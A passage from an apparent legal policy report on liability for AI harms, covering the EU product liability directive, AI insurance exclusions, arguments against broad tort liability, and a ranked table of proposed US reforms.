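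The directive treats software as a product, an issue on which American judges have split in the betting-app cases. The rule covers AI systems and applies whether the software runs on a phone or on its developer's servers. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. Manufacturers are liable without proof of carelessness for death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or personal data. They cannot exclude this liability by contract. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect all of it from any of them.

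The victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose a teenager in France kills himself after long conversations with a newly released chatbot. If his parents present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, such as his chat logs, the court can order the developer to disclose its tests, with some protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the developer refuses, or if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents may need to show only that the chatbot was likely defective, or that the defect likely contributed to the death. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

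American plaintiffs whose claims survive a motion to dismiss can already demand a company's internal documents, so copying the disclosure rule would add little. The presumptions would help plaintiffs more, but they could make some developers pay for harm their products did not cause.

Many people who lack a workable claim in the United States would also lack one under the directive. It does not cover purely financial loss, reputational harm, discrimination or damage to business property. Most countries can also excuse a developer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which may matter a great deal for AI.

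Claims over bad advice are also difficult, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's top court ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her aching foot for two to five hours, when the article should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer will cite that case, and the user will answer that software that produces dangerous advice is itself defective.

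Older chatbots may come under the new rules only gradually. Under the directive's preamble, an update that substantially changes a product should count as putting a new product on the market, so developers and victims may argue over which updates were substantial.

The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue under national fault rules. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Job applicants and others whose losses fall outside product liability could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

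### Insurance and its exclusions

Many companies may have less insurance for AI harms than they think, which could leave victims with valid claims unpaid. Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* finds that ordinary business policies usually don't cover mental or emotional harm and often exclude sexual misconduct. A chatbot company defending a suit like A.F.'s might have no policy that applies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has also offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026.

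Insurance also affects who sues. Lawyers tend to choose insured defendants and word complaints so that the policy applies, so a broad exclusion can make a valid claim hardly worth bringing. Henson recommends specialized policies for harm caused by algorithms.

A legislature could make such policies compulsory. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for operators of high-risk AI, with liability for injuries capped at €2 million, but the 2024 directive does not require insurance. Compulsory insurance would help victims collect but would not remove any legal barrier.

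Insurers may be reluctant to cover AI because many customers' systems can fail at once. An insurer with 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $200,000 claim in a given year, expects to pay $20 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, like car crashes, it will nearly always pay between $14 million and $26 million. If every customer uses the same model and one bad update would affect them all, it will pay nothing in most years and $2 billion about one year in a hundred. Premiums would have to cover that loss, and start-ups that could not afford them would have to close or sell to a larger company. A government could take over the largest losses, as the United States once did for nuclear plants, but taxpayers would then bear part of the developers' risk.

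### The case against wider liability

The commentary in AI Frontiers calls suits like Megan Garcia's "unquestionably warranted" but argues against relying on tort law as the main way to control AI. Nobody has agreed on what reasonable care means for a technology that even its makers do not fully understand. Judges without technical training would have to decide that case by case, and their rulings could shape a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

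State liability laws would add to the uncertainty, and small developers might avoid some states or products. Companies might also focus on producing paperwork that looks good in court, which the commentary calls "accountability theatre".

At the hearing Roll Call covered, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. A company that must delay a model for legal review loses time to competitors that American courts cannot easily reach. Such effects can be large, as when patenting fell after implant makers lost their suppliers.

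Over-deterrence is especially likely when a product is free. Suppose a free chatbot's medical answers save 100 lives a year and cause five deaths. If the five families could sue, the developer's lawyers would advise the company to stop answering medical questions, and 95 more people would die each year.

These are good arguments against strict liability for everything an AI system does. They are less persuasive against negligence suits, which a careful developer should win. They provide very little reason to oppose restoring claims for conduct that is already unlawful, such as overcharging customers.

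### Ranking the reforms

The reforms ranked highest here would help many people who have no workable claim and pose little risk to useful products. Reforms that mainly help people who can already sue rank lower.

| Reform, best first | Barrier removed | Main obstacles left | Who gains | Over-deterrence risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No class waivers for small consumer claims | Class waiver | SLUSA, contract caps on damages | Customers with small losses | Low to moderate |
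| Civil part of the Hawley-Murphy bill | Intent requirement | Proof of carelessness | Companies that agents hack | Low to moderate |
| Rhode Island's comparison with a human | Missing duty or intent | Losses a human would not owe | Strangers whom an agent defrauds or injures | Moderate |
| SLUSA exception for automated advice | SLUSA | Class waiver | Clients of robo-advisers | Moderate |
| Narrow Section 230 exclusion | Immunity | Fault, First Amendment | Some people whom a model defames or depicts | Low |
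| AB 316 | Autonomy defense | Nearly all others | Few people | Very low |
| European presumptions | Difficulty of proof | Financial loss | Injured people who lack evidence | Moderate |
| Joint and several liability | Another defendant's inability to pay | Blame placed on the victim | People who can already sue | Moderate |
| Compulsory insurance | Defendant's inability to pay | All legal barriers | People who can already sue | Moderate to high |
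| CLAIM Act draft | Proof of carelessness | Possibly financial loss | Third parties | High unless limited |
| AI LEAD Act as introduced | Most of them | Section 230, perhaps arbitration | Almost anyone whom software harms | High |

Colorado's rule is missing because it divides responsibility without giving victims a new way to recover.

The AI LEAD Act ranks last even though it would close the most gaps, and someone who cared mainly about compensation could reasonably rank it first. Most of the danger comes from a few provisions. The bill would belong near the top if Congress narrowed its definition of AI, applied it only to future harm, and required proof of carelessness when the loss is purely financial. The CLAIM Act would also rank higher if it covered only conduct that would be wrongful if a human did it.

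To preserve class actions for clients of automated advisers, Congress would need to enact both the SLUSA exception and the limit on class waivers, because either SLUSA or a class waiver alone can stop a class action.
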